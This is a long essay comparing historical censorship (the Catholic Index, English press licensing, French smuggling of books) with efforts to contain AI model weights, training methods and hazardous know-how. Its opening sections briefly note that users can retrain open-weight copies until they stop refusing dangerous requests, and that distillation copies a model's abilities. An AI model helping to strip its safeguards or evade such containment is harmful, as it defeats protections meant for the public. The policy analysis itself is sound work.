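# What the History of Censorship Implies for Containing Dangerous AI Knowledge

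## What is to be contained, and what would count as success

Censorship is the suppression of speech, writing or other information by an authority that considers it harmful. Secrecy is closely related, but it means that whoever holds the information never releases it. Churches and states have practised both for centuries, mostly against books, and since the 1940s also against technical knowledge about weapons and codes. Governments and AI companies now want to withhold some of the knowledge used to build AI and some of the knowledge AI produces. There is a long record of how similar attempts by earlier authorities turned out.

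That record is hard to apply to AI because past censors mostly faced books. A book is easy to copy, any literate person can use it, and it has no effect until somebody reads it and acts. An AI model is also easy to copy, but it can need expensive hardware, and once running it can do work that its user could not. Whether censorship "works" therefore depends on what an authority wants to contain, what it hopes to achieve, and how much leakage it can tolerate.

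### Weights, methods and know-how

Current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying numerical strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, gives the usual account of training. A developer runs huge quantities of text, images or other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve the network when it makes a mistake. The final numbers are the model weights, and they contain everything the model has learned. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a finished model as "a large file on a computer" in the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness*.

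Copying that file is easy. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable disk. Running the model takes far more hardware and skill. The computer has to do arithmetic on a great many of the weights to produce each word or part of a word, so they need to sit in very fast memory close to the processors. One specialised AI chip can hold only part of a model that size, so the operator needs a bank of them, at tens of thousands of dollars each, and people who know how to make them work together. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some models are small enough for a personal device. Whatever the model's size, anyone who obtains the weights avoids the cost of developing it, which for a leading system runs to hundreds of millions of dollars.

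An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, though the developer usually keeps the training data and code private. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can then use the model as they like, including for cyber attacks. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. The company also cannot see what people do with their copies, and users can retrain a copy until it stops refusing dangerous requests. This admission is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind the framework is Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models itself.

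Training methods are the unpublished techniques and data choices by which a developer builds a strong model. People in the field also call them algorithmic secrets. The American research institute RAND dealt with the theft of weights in 2024, in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, and then found that methods needed separate treatment. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, explain why. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers. Methods are scattered through code, documents, messages and the heads of staff, where some of them exist only as tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and from each other and never fully write down. Other methods are so compact that an employee could give them away in a casual conversation. Experts at the RAND workshop put the transformer in that class, the network design on which most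 leading models now rest. (Google researchers published it openly in 2017.)

Anyone with the hardware can use stolen weights at once, whereas using a stolen method also takes computing power, data and engineers. A thief who has these can apply the method to every model they build afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this technique before its publication would still have had to train a language model, but could have made any model they trained far more usable. A method can also lose its value through rediscovery, when someone independently arrives at knowledge that another is withholding, so the advantage lasts anywhere from weeks to years.

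Hazardous know-how is information that would help someone do great harm and that a model can give to anyone who asks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that in biology and chemistry, models can provide expert-level laboratory instructions and details about pathogens. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. It is hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds novices back. For computer intrusion, the report cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

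Much of this know-how is older than AI, and some of it sits in public libraries. But models now also produce hazardous knowledge that nobody had before. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If two companies independently reached such findings within months of each other, a third can probably do it too, however discreet the first two are.

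In practice the three targets overlap. Whoever has the weights also has whatever hazardous know-how the model absorbed, and whoever has the methods and enough hardware can make new weights. Distillation is a way around both. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as training a second model on the outputs of the first, so that it picks up the first model's abilities. This doesn't require access to the original weights. Toner (2026) cautioned in US Senate testimony against treating distillation as the whole problem, since Chinese engineers also innovate on their own and American companies are also exposed to hackers and disloyal insiders.

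### Five aims of suppression

The historian Ada Palmer told UChicago News that bodies like the Inquisition rarely tried to destroy every copy of a book. People tend to picture censorship this way, but destroying every copy is only one of at least five aims, and a measure can serve one of them well while failing at another.

Destroying every copy is the most ambitious goal. The Catholic Church's main tool against books was the Index, a list of books and authors that it forbade Catholics to read, print or own. The Church also issued expurgation lists, which identified passages to delete or correct so that the rest of a book could circulate. Catholic printers could learn from these lists what the Church would not allow. In 1627 Thomas James, who had been the first librarian of the Bodleian Library in Protestant Oxford, recommended the same lists as a guide to the books most worth collecting.

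Delaying spread is a more modest goal, and it helps only if somebody uses the time. The cryptographic weaknesses are a current example. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods. Meanwhile, they are moving their own systems to newer cryptography and plan to finish in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre would confirm only that the discovery was new and valid, and declined to name the affected algorithms. If nobody else works out the details before most users have switched, the delay will have succeeded even if everything comes out later. The secrecy no longer hides the existence of a weakness, because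 the governments deliberately disclosed it to get others to hurry.

An authority may also want to limit who can read a work. The Catholic Church banned Conrad Gesner's *Historiae animalium*, a great work of Renaissance zoology, because Gesner was a Protestant. A Catholic scholar could still apply for a reading licence, which allowed a named person to own and read prohibited books. Such a system depends on copies surviving. The closest equivalent in AI is restricted access, where a developer offers a model or an ability only to vetted users, through a service it controls.

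Censorship can also discourage new work. The Roman Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633 and failed to silence his ideas. But the news frightened René Descartes into holding back a treatise he had just finished, and he later reworked it into something far more orthodox. Historians call this a chilling effect, in which work that no one banned is lost because people avoid whatever might attract a ban. This skews the historical record, making censors' failures to destroy work easier to see than their successes in discouraging it. Scholars can count smuggled books that ended up in libraries, but a book that a frightened author never wrote usually leaves no trace.

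Finally, marking a boundary means showing people what an authority condemns, whether or not they can get it. In 1966 the Vatican announced that the Index no longer had the force of church law and that its penalties had lapsed, but that it kept its moral value as a warning. From then on the list could hardly keep a book from anyone who wanted it, but a believer could still consult it to learn what the Church thought dangerous.

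### How many leaks an authority can bear

A ruler who defends an orthodoxy cares about what most people believe, so a ban that leaks can still succeed. Suppose it keeps a heretical book from 95 of every 100 people who would otherwise have read it. The other five may adopt the heresy, but schools and churches still teach the orthodoxy to everyone around them. The ruler can even license a few trusted scholars to read the book and refute it. The damage grows roughly with the number of readers, though some leaks matter more than others, because a printer across the border can turn one copy into a thousand.

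For someone guarding a means of mass harm, the same 95% may be worth very little, because one capable and malicious reader is enough to cause the harm. The danger grows with each person who obtains the knowledge, even if almost all of them are harmless.

This contrast holds most strongly where knowledge alone is enough to do the damage, and often it is not. An attacker with instructions may still lack materials or practical skill. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that the largest open-weight models add to the risk of misuse mainly by well-resourced actors, because serving and retraining these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. That barrier is real, though I would not count on it staying the same.

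The same authors point out that one person who strips the safeguards from a model can give the altered copy to many others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite evidence that the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a model that requires a giant training run today would need about one sixty-fourth of the computing power four years later. So a leak that is tolerable now because few people can exploit it may not stay tolerable.

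AI companies also have a commercial motive, which falls between these two cases. A company needs only enough delay to stay ahead of its competitors, not perfect secrecy. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber abilities. That gap is a company's lead over its rivals, and it is also the time in which hospitals and power utilities can repair their systems.

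### Three instruments

Prior licensing forbids printing anything until an official has approved it. It needs a control point, a stage that production or distribution must pass through and that an authority can supervise. The English Crown created one by confining printing to the two universities and a small London trade, which at one time had 21 printers with 53 presses. AI may now have a similar control point, since the few companies with very large computing centres are about as easy to find as those 21 printers were. In *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, Constantin (2026) relays an Axios report that the US National Security Agency reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

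When a ban comes after publication, the authority lets a work appear and then forbids it, seizes copies or punishes those who hold them. This saves labour because the censor need not read everything in advance. The Roman censors often waited for someone to denounce a book, and some important works escaped the Index because nobody did. But copies are already in circulation when the ban arrives, and copies of an open-weight model may be on thousands of disks within a day. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once a model is released but holds that governments can still act at the right chokepoints. The costly hardware that the largest models need is an obvious candidate.

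Secrecy at the source means that the people who hold the knowledge never release it, so there are no copies in circulation to confiscate or smuggle. Its success depends on whether those people stay silent, how well they guard against theft, and how soon an outsider discovers the same thing. Secrecy suits model weights and methods that are still inside a company. It cannot contain know-how that is already in print, and the most a developer can do about that is make sure that its own model does not teach it.

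### The main historical cases

The cases below supply most of the evidence on how these instruments performed.

| Period | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1544–1966 | Catholic Europe | Paris theologians issued an early Index in 1544. Rome followed with its own in 1559 and a milder version in 1564, and from 1571 a permanent committee of cardinals kept the list up to date. |
| 1557–1695 | England | The Crown chartered the Stationers' Company, the London printers' guild, in 1557 and used it to police the press. Prior licensing ended, after several interruptions, when Parliament let the law lapse in 1695. |
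| 1772–83 | Qing China | The Qianlong emperor had officials search the empire's libraries for a vast imperial collection. They also hunted down and burned books they judged hostile to the dynasty. |
| Before 1789 | France | Royal censors examined manuscripts before printing. Publishers beyond the border printed what the censors would not pass, and smugglers brought it in. |
| From 1940 | United States and its allies | Physicists, and then governments, withheld nuclear research. During the Cold War, secrecy extended to weapon designs, some patents and parts of cryptography. |
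| From the 1990s | China and elsewhere | Governments blocked foreign websites and removed domestic posts. |

No single row matches AI. The book bans concern a finished product that anyone can copy, so they are the closest precedent for open-weight models, although running a model, unlike reading a book, requires a bank of chips. Nuclear secrecy is a better guide to training methods and hazardous know-how, because a nuclear rival also needed skilled people and heavy equipment as well as information.

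In nearly all the cases, the censor's authority stopped at a border. The Pope could enforce the Index directly in the Papal States, but elsewhere he needed civil rulers to adopt it, and the French Crown never recognised it. Forbidden printing that moved abroad is an example of displacement, the shift of production to a place the censor does not control. Most of the capable open-weight models now come from Chinese developers, so an American or European ban on releasing weights would face the same problem from the start.

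## How the Index was applied in Italy: the Church's own records

The Index had its best chance of working in Italy, where the Pope governed a large territory himself and the other states were Catholic. Historians can also study how the censors worked there, because in 1998 the Vatican opened to researchers the archives of the Roman Inquisition (the Church's court for heresy) and the Congregation of the Index (the cardinals' committee in charge of the list).

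### What is in the archives

The files hold minutes, letters to and from local inquisitors, censors' notes on which passages to cut, and petitions from readers. In *Forbidden Knowledge* (2020), the historian Hannah Marcus uses all of these, including nearly 6,000 requests for reading licences. Officials wrote much of this material for each other, so it can be frank. In 1619 a cardinal told the Congregation about a new history of the Council of Trent, the assembly of bishops that had set Catholic policy after the Reformation. The book, by the Venetian friar Paolo Sarpi, had come out in London under a false name. McMahon and Marcus (2025) quote the minutes of the meeting in *Beyond Sarpi*. The members ordered a ban at once because of the book's title and its dedication to the Protestant king of England, while admitting that they had no copy.

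Part of the Inquisition's archive no longer exists, and other parts ended up in Paris and Dublin (Marcus 2017). The licence records stop listing titles and authors systematically in the mid-1630s. Outside Rome, Venice has the best surviving files. The publisher of Grendler (1977), *The Roman Inquisition and the Venetian Press, 1540-1605*, describes the Venetian Inquisition's records as almost complete, but Del Col (2023) notes that some files from before 1570 are missing and estimates how many from an old numbering of the folders.

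A bigger problem is that the files record only readers who asked for permission or were caught. Grendler remarks that most of the humbler people in the Venetian book trade left no trace unless they got into trouble with the Inquisition. A doctor who kept a forbidden book and told nobody would have left no trace either. The number of licence requests therefore measures how many people were willing to ask, and is weak evidence of how many were reading forbidden books.

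Thousands of volumes in libraries around the world still have inked-out names, pasted-over paragraphs and missing pages. Marcus treats them as a scattered archive. Historians can tell from these copies what owners actually did with the Church's instructions, though the evidence excludes books that were burned.

### From the list to the bookshop

Grendler estimates that Venice alone printed between 15,000 and 17,500 editions in the sixteenth century. A normal print run was about 1,000 copies, which makes 15 to 20 million books. Censors in Rome could not have read more than a small fraction of this output.

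Banning by author let officials condemn a book without opening it. Paul IV's Index of 1559 covered nearly 600 authors. *Escaping the Index of Prohibited Books*, an extract from a book by Marcus (2020), describes its three classes. One listed authors whose entire output was forbidden, including all Protestants, whatever they wrote about. Another listed particular works by Catholics, and the last covered anonymous books and books of uncertain authorship. The 1559 Index also banned the Bible in Italian and other everyday languages.

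The Index of 1564 came with ten general rules for books not yet listed. Bridwell Library's *Ten Rules for the Censorship of Texts* summarizes them in English. The rules prescribe four kinds of treatment.

| Treatment | Texts |
|---|---|
| Ban | Books that popes or councils had condemned before 1515; everything by the leaders of heresies; other heretics' books on theology; heretics' translations of the Bible; obscene works, with an exception for adults reading the classics; books on magic and astrology |
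| Approval | Bible translations into everyday languages by Catholic scholars; heretics' translations of other texts |
| Correction | Compilations of earlier works that heretics had edited; theology in everyday languages; sound books with isolated heresies in them |
| Prior licensing | Every new book, by the bishop and the inquisitor |

Comino, Galasso and Graziano (2021), in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, point out that the rule on obscenity did not define the term, so one inquisitor could pass a book that another seized. A book that needed correction was "suspended", meaning that nobody could sell it until a censor had dealt with it, which took months and sometimes years.

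To publicize the Index, priests read it aloud from the pulpit and nailed it to cathedral doors, and inquisitors gave copies to booksellers. In 1559 booksellers had to give the local inquisitor a list of their stock, and priests had to refuse absolution to anyone who owned a forbidden book. Confession was an easy way to enforce the rules, because devout Catholics had to confess regularly anyway and the Inquisition did not have to search their houses.

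Inspection took more work. Venice had two convenient places to inspect books, its customs houses and its bookshops. An officer of the Inquisition worked beside the state's customs officials and checked incoming shipments, according to an article from the Primo Levi Center. Most of the shops were in a small area between St Mark's and the Rialto bridge, though Grendler also mentions stalls on the bridge and hawkers in the square. In Marcus's summary of Grendler's account, booksellers always seemed to have something forbidden under the bench, or to be dropping it into a canal just before the inquisitor arrived.

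A fine was the most common penalty for those who were caught. Inquisitors also confiscated stock, which could hurt a small trader more than a fine, and had some booksellers arrested. Excommunication frightened even booksellers who detested the censorship, because they still accepted the Pope's religious authority.

None of this worked in Venice until the government wanted it to. The Venetians had ignored Rome's complaints about heretical books for years, while they were on good terms with England and the German Protestant princes. In 1547 Henry VIII died and the Emperor Charles V defeated the princes. Venice suddenly had few allies left, and it set up a heresy court of three churchmen and three noblemen. Comino and colleagues trace what followed. The court drew up a list of banned books in 1549, but the publishers objected and nobody enforced it. Another list failed in 1554. The Index of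 1559 was the first that Venice widely enforced (its measurable effect on the printers is covered with the statistical studies). After a new and longer Index in 1596, the printers won concessions in an agreement between Venice and Rome, and forbidden books came back into circulation during the seventeenth century.

Even in 1559, civil rulers bargained over book burning. The Venetian government told the Inquisition that it would have to buy any books it wanted to burn. In Florence, Duke Cosimo de' Medici proposed a "fire for show" to spare the poor booksellers.

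### Useful books by heretics

The 1559 Index included 47 authors who had trained or worked as physicians. Church officials banned nearly all of them for their religious affiliations and had few objections to their medicine. The bans severely affected Italian doctors because learned medicine then relied on ancient Greek authors such as Galen, and Protestants in northern Europe had produced many of the best editions and translations.

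Leonhart Fuchs, a German Protestant, was one of them. He edited and commented on Galen and wrote a book on plants that doctors valued for its precise pictures. Under the rules of 1559, a Catholic doctor who owned either work was supposed to give it up.

The doctors complained immediately. Andrea Pasquale, physician to the Duke of Tuscany, blamed the monks who had drawn up the list: "If there had been physicians or philosophers present, it would not have happened". Professors at Bologna were meant to bring in their books for burning, but instead they sent in lists of "most useful and necessary" titles and asked for exemptions. The Master of the Sacred Palace, the Pope's theologian, refused to license the whole university but said that individual doctors could apply. Rome had issued softer instructions within two months of the ban. Ippolito Salviani, the Pope's own physician, had written in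 October 1558 that a new book by Conrad Gesner would need a licence, but added, "I know that they will give me a license."

For everybody else, the Church's solution was expurgation. Medical scholars were the obvious people to compile the lists of passages to delete. Between 1596 and 1607 the Church asked theologians and laymen across Italy to do this work, including a committee at Padua, the leading medical university.

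The Padua committee mostly failed. Craig Martin (2021), reviewing *Forbidden Knowledge*, writes that the censors could not get hold of the books because owners would not part with them, and that few scholars finished the dull job of marking passages. Davies (2021), in another review of the book, adds poor coordination between Rome and the regional committees. The professors also had good reason to go slowly, since the job meant damaging books that they and their colleagues used. One of the few who did take part was Cesare Cremonini, a philosopher whose own orthodoxy was in doubt. He seems to have joined to get on better terms with the authorities, and taking part helped him when the Church later investigated him.

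Girolamo Rossi, a physician in Ravenna, was far more willing. He prepared expurgations of more than a dozen books and sent them to Rome. Even in Rome, rival offices obstructed each other, and the official list appeared only because the Master of the Sacred Palace, Giovanni Maria Guanzelli, pushed it through on his own. His *Index Expurgatorius* came out in 1607, 48 years after the original ban, and left out much of what Rossi had sent.

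The 1607 volume printed the approved deletions for each book it covered, so that owners could censor their own copies. Most deletions concerned astrology, demons and signs that an author or someone he praised was Protestant. Girolamo Cardano, a Catholic physician and mathematician, had published a horoscope of Jesus Christ, and owners cut those pages out. In Fuchs's case, the main target was his name. In one copy of his commentary on Galen, a reader added pen strokes to the printed letters until "Leonharti Fuchsii" became gibberish, but left the medical content unchanged. A censor following the Spanish Index of 1612 even crossed out the word "useful" in a bibliography that praised Fuchs.

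Owners' enthusiasm for this work varied widely. Some used a blade or thick ink, while others drew a thin line that anyone could read through.

### Who could get a licence

A reader asked for permission by giving his name and usually the books he wanted. In Rome he applied to the Master of the Sacred Palace, and elsewhere in Italy to the Inquisition or the Congregation of the Index. After 1607 a successful applicant normally had to make the official deletions himself.

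Physicians received only about a tenth of the licences in Marcus's collection of nearly 6,000 requests, so licensed reading had spread well beyond medicine. McMahon and Marcus found at least 521 requests, made over about twenty years, for forbidden books about the Council of Trent. The applicants who gave an occupation included 61 monks, 60 lawyers, 39 priests and 39 canons. At least 29 bishops applied, and Rome almost always approved their requests. One bishop got permission to read Machiavelli's *The Prince*, which the censors rarely allowed. Pietro Paolo Bonzi, a still-life painter, asked for Fuchs's book on plants along with a stack of law and history books.

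Many of the Trent requests were for a legal commentary by Agostinho Barbosa, a Portuguese churchman. It was already popular when the cardinals who interpreted the Council decided in 1621 that it broke a rule against commentary. The Congregation of the Index thought the ban would be hard to enforce, because it covered many authors whose books people needed, so it let everyone who asked have a licence. Readers of these commentaries did not have to cross anything out, so the only control was over who held a copy, as with restricted access to AI models. Cardinal Federico Borromeo got permission to keep forbidden books in his library in Milan, but he had to make sure that they did not reach other people.

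Refusals were rare in this sample, but that doesn't mean anyone could get a licence. People who expected a refusal had little reason to apply, and applying would reveal to the Inquisition which books interested them. Martin notes that licences went largely to the powerful and to professionals in good standing with the Church.

For those people, the forbidden medical books gradually became ordinary again. By the middle of the seventeenth century, the Vatican Library, Borromeo's library in Milan and the Marciana in Venice all had them on their shelves. The Marciana catalogued them under "diversi", a miscellaneous category where nobody would come across them by accident. Doctors were still applying to read Fuchs decades after his death. In 1670 the physician Francesco Redi, who had a licence for many forbidden books, joked about them without apparent fear in a letter to Prince Leopoldo de' Medici.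 He wrote that if God had forbidden him books instead of fruit, he would have done worse than Adam.

### Repression or compromise

Historians disagree about how to interpret all this. Gigliola Fragnito stresses how much the Church managed to suppress. Her *Le letture sospette* describes how, within a few decades, the papacy turned censorship from an occasional activity into a permanent one with its own institutions. She is best known for her work on the Bible in Italian. The 1564 rules still allowed Catholic translations with approval, and *La Bibbia al rogo* (1997) traces how the Church came to forbid people to read scripture for themselves. A reviewer of her later book *Proibito capire* (2005) calls the campaign successful.

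The Church treated books of prayer similarly. *Forbidden Prayer*, Giorgio Caravale's study of devotional works in Italian, describes the Church's efforts to purge them of heresy and superstition and to make everyone pray in the same way. Rome worried about these books because they had a mass readership.

Marcus describes censorship as a compromise that kept some texts from circulating but gave others a recognised place in Catholic learning, because doctors and churchmen had to discuss what each book was good for. She calls it a limited form of promulgation. Machielsen (2021), reviewing her book in *Times Higher Education*, describes the compromise less favourably as "complex (and leaky)".

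The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since Fragnito mostly studies books for ordinary people and Marcus studies books for doctors. Marcus says her work complements Fragnito's conclusion that the bans created two levels of communication, one for people with a classical education and a lower one for people who knew no Latin. The remaining dispute is over which group should count in judging whether the Index worked. Most Italians were not physicians, which favours Fragnito, but a historian of science has good reason to care more about a few hundred doctors than about the general public.

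In *Tools for Thinking About Censorship*, on her blog Ex Urbe, Ada Palmer argues that censors rarely tried to destroy every copy of a book, largely because of the cost. Inquisitors never had enough staff, and searching thousands of houses for a book costs far more than one public burning that frightens the owners into destroying their own copies. (Her ratio of a thousand to one is an illustration, not a measurement.) According to Palmer, most censorship is self-censorship that an authority has deliberately encouraged.

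Palmer concludes that the purpose of expurgation was to leave visible black marks, because they reminded every later reader of the Inquisition's power. Her best evidence is the labour involved. A copy of a Cardano treatise in Chicago has passages inked out or cut out on page after page, which must have taken someone who read Latin hours, while burning the book would have taken seconds. In Gesner's encyclopedia of animals, readers had to strike out the words "learned and excellent" wherever he thanked a Protestant for a picture.

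Some of that labour has a simpler explanation: doctors wanted the books, and the Church wanted doctors. Burning Cardano's books would have been quicker, but it would have antagonized Italy's medical faculties. The owner often did the crossing-out, which saved the Inquisition the work. Palmer's argument is stronger for the deleted names. Nobody needed to remove Fuchs's name to make his botany safe, and according to Davies, Marcus also thinks the deletions were meant to mark who belonged to the Catholic community, not to make readers forget Fuchs.

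The files also contain signs of the self-censorship Palmer describes. Rossi became so used to hunting for heretics in other people's books that he deleted references to heretics from his own manuscripts. Readers of the Trent commentaries had long used handwritten collections of similar material without asking permission, but after the ban on the printed versions they began to request it for the handwritten ones too. It is harder to establish whether the Church planned such effects. Palmer says that the Inquisition tried Galileo to scare Descartes, but Descartes's fright is not evidence that anyone in Rome had him in mind.

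The burnings are the main difficulty for Palmer's account. In 1553 the Roman Inquisition ordered the burning of the Talmud, the central collection of Jewish law and commentary, all over Italy. Venice obeyed, and its large Hebrew printing industry disappeared for at least ten years. Some of that printing moved to smaller towns such as Sabbioneta and Cremona. In 1564 Pius IV allowed the Talmud again, provided it was censored and did not have the word "Talmud" on the title page. That concession fits Palmer's view rather well, but the 1553 burning looks like a real attempt to destroy the Talmud.

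Duke Cosimo's "fire for show" is also a difficulty for Palmer's argument. An inquisitor with the priorities she describes should have wanted a purely symbolic bonfire, but Cardinal Ghislieri in Rome had no sympathy with such efforts to spare the booksellers. In a plague, he said, people willingly burned the contents of infected houses. Ghislieri later became Pius V and founded the Congregation of the Index. Some of the destruction was real, and in April 1559 a friend wrote to console the naturalist Ulisse Aldrovandi on the burning of part of his library in Bologna. Marcus thinks Aldrovandi probably lost his religious books and kept most of the medical ones.

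The Church seems to have had different aims for different books. It tried to destroy works by Luther and Calvin and, for a time, the Talmud. It wanted medical books corrected, and for the Trent commentaries it was content to know who was reading them.

Across all of these, suppression worked better against readers without Latin or a profession than against experts who could argue for access. A doctor could name the book he needed and explain why, and he had colleagues who would complain alongside him. Someone who wanted to read the Gospels at home in Italian had no comparable argument, and Rome regarded that kind of reading as the danger. Language probably affected supply too. Printers in Basel or Lyon could sell a Latin medical book all over Europe even if the Pope objected. The market for books in Italian was mostly in Italy, where the Inquisition could inspect the printers.

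The evidence is weaker for ordinary readers, who seldom petitioned anyone and so barely appear in the licence files. Expertise was also not enough to get a licence when Rome cared strongly about a book. In 1633 Barbosa, by then a well-known legal scholar, applied to read a long list of forbidden works, including his own commentary and Sarpi's history of the Council, but Rome did not allow him to read Sarpi.

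## State licensing and the smuggling trade: registers and account books

Rome policed books through inquisitors and confessors, who had no commercial stake in the result. The English Crown gave the job to the London printers' guild, whose members profited from it, and France did much the same with the guild in Paris. Officials in both countries kept registers of the books they had permitted. For France, historians also have the papers of a foreign firm that sold books the officials had not permitted.

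### England: a monopoly in return for policing

In 1557 Mary I and her husband Philip granted a charter to the Stationers' Company. From then on only its members, and a few people with royal patents, could legally print in England. The charter let the company's officers search any printer's or bookseller's premises, seize illegal books and jail offenders for three months. Mary wanted to stop Protestant books, but her Protestant half-sister Elizabeth confirmed the charter in 1559 and used the company against Catholic ones.

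The printers had their own reason to cooperate. A member who entered a title in the company's register gained the sole right to print it, and some members held royal patents on steady sellers such as psalm books, almanacs and school primers. An illegal press threatened the income from these rights whatever it printed, and officers searching for pirated psalm books could easily find seditious pamphlets.

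The Crown also limited the number of workshops. In 1586 the royal court of Star Chamber confined printing to London, apart from one press at each university, and banned new presses until the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London thought there were few enough. A decree of 1637 allowed 20 master printers and four makers of type. Fewer workshops were easier to inspect, and a printer with steady work had less need to take dangerous jobs. But the limits also left trained men with no hope of owning a shop, and these men could run secret presses. To deal with this, the 1637 decree ordered the masters to take on unemployed printers.

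Raids could also drive a known printer into hiding. In April 1588 the company's officers seized Robert Waldegrave's press in London because he had printed a Puritan book. By October he was printing the Marprelate tracts, which mocked the bishops, on a press that sympathisers moved from one country house to another. The authorities did not find the operation until August 1589, near Manchester, and by then another printer had replaced him.

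Parliament abolished Star Chamber in July 1641, and the decrees lost their force. Roughly 850 titles survive from 1640, about 2,000 from 1641 and about 4,000 from 1642. The London bookseller George Thomason, who tried to collect everything published, kept 22 pamphlets from 1640 and nearly 2,000 from 1642, though he only began collecting late in 1640.

These counts exaggerate how much more the presses were printing. A pamphlet might take one or two sheets of paper and a learned book a hundred, so a printer could produce far more titles on the same press by switching to short ones. People also wanted news as civil war approached, but printers could hardly have met that demand so openly under the old rules. Parliament disliked the result and brought licensing back in 1643. John Milton attacked the new rules in *Areopagitica*, which came out the next year without a licence.

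After the monarchy returned, the Licensing Act of 1662 restored most of the old system. It required a licence before printing, revived the target of 20 master printers and made importers bring foreign books in through London. Roger L'Estrange, the Crown's appointed supervisor of the press, counted about 60 printing houses in 1663. He argued that the Stationers were the wrong people to police them, since they made money from the books they were supposed to suppress. The company's commercial motive worked well against pirates but was less reliable when a member had printed a banned book that sold well.

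The Act lapsed in 1679, returned in 1685 and ended for good in 1695, when the House of Commons refused to renew it. The Commons gave the Lords 18 reasons, none of which was that people have a right to publish. Several concerned the company's monopoly, which let it charge high prices for bad editions of the classics. Another was that customs officers could not open a package of books until a Stationer and a scholar arrived, but could not know it held books until they opened it. The Commons also objected to searches of private houses. The monopoly that had given printers a reason to enforce the law was one of Parliament's main reasons for dropping it.

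Authors and printers could still go to prison for seditious libel, but only after publication. Printers soon set up in provincial towns, and London had a daily newspaper by 1702.

### France: privileges and tacit permissions

French publishers needed approval before printing until the Revolution. *The French Government and the Policing of the Extra-Territorial Print Trade, 1770-1789* (Seaward, 2013) describes how the directorate of the book trade gave manuscripts to censors. If the censor approved, the publisher could obtain a privilege, which was both the king's endorsement and an exclusive right to sell the book.

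According to Robert Darnton's *Reading, Writing, and Publishing in Eighteenth-Century France* (1971), the Paris guild had 36 master printers and about a hundred booksellers, and its officials inspected imported books every Tuesday and Friday and hunted for illegal ones. A master caught dealing in illegal books could lose his guild place, which would normally pass to his widow or son. Most masters preferred a safe profit on a prayer book to the risk of a secret edition of Voltaire.

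Many manuscripts were too risky for the king to endorse but not bad enough to ban, and the directorate could give these a tacit permission. Chrétien-Guillaume de Lamoignon de Malesherbes, who became director in 1750, made the practice common. Simon Burrows, a historian of the book trade, explains in *Forgotten Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France* that the publisher had to put a false place of publication, usually a foreign one, on the title page. A book marked "London" might therefore have come from a Paris press with an official's consent. Robert Estivals, who compiled statistics on French publishing, recorded 3,663 editions with tacit permissions. Burrows assumes an average print run of 1,000, which makes about 3.7 million copies.

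The arrangement let the government keep a book in France, and retain some influence over it, without endorsing it. If the censors refused a book, its author could send the manuscript to Amsterdam or Geneva. Officials also used even vaguer forms of toleration, many of which they never wrote down.

The registers are therefore a poor guide to what people read. Publishers registered about 30,000 titles between 1723 and 1789, but Darnton points out that an entry does not show how many copies the publisher printed, or whether he printed the book at all. The registers also omit manuscripts that publishers never submitted because they expected a refusal.

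### A shipment from Neuchâtel

The Société typographique de Neuchâtel (STN) was one of many foreign firms that sold books to France. It opened in 1769 in Neuchâtel, a principality near the French border that was then ruled by the king of Prussia and is now part of Switzerland. The STN reprinted French books without the privilege holder's consent and got others by swapping stock with fellow publishers.

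French booksellers ordered by letter, often from a catalogue. The firm's printed catalogue carried its name and address and offered Bibles and works of natural history. The firm also secretly circulated a handwritten catalogue headed "philosophical books", which listed Rousseau's *Social Contract* together with pornography and the supposed memoirs of Louis XV's mistress.

The books travelled as unbound sheets. According to History Today's review of *A Literary Tour de France*, a later book by Darnton, the STN sent them in 50-pound bales and hid the illegal sheets among innocuous ones. Much of this traffic went by ordinary wagon on the main roads. At the border the driver got a customs permit that protected the bales from inspection until they reached a named town. There an official of the local booksellers' guild was supposed to examine them and sign the permit, which the driver then took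 back to the border. If the official was in league with the STN, he signed without impounding anything. The bales could then go on towards Paris, because nobody inspected books already moving inside France.

The other way in was over the Jura mountains with hired carriers. Some agents sold "insurance", a promise of safe passage, but the carriers available to the STN in October 1783 did not. Its agent at the border, François Michaut, wrote that they charged 12 livres a quintal (100 pounds) and would do their best but take no responsibility for the goods. At that price they wanted the STN to guarantee that the books did not attack religion or important people, because they feared what would happen to them if an inspector found such works in their packs.

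The inspectors worked for the General Farm, a private company that collected taxes for the king. They received a reward and part of the goods whenever they made a seizure, so a bribe had to compete with both. In October 1784 another agent, Faivre, told the STN that he was negotiating with one of the Farm's employees to let the bales through at night and show him the safe roads.

Darnton's sources give charges for three stages of the journey.

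| Stage | Charge |
|---|---|
| Over the Jura to Pontarlier | 12 livres a quintal, plus a drink for each carrier |
| Through the guild at Lyon | 5 livres a quintal |
| From Versailles into Paris | 12 livres a quintal |

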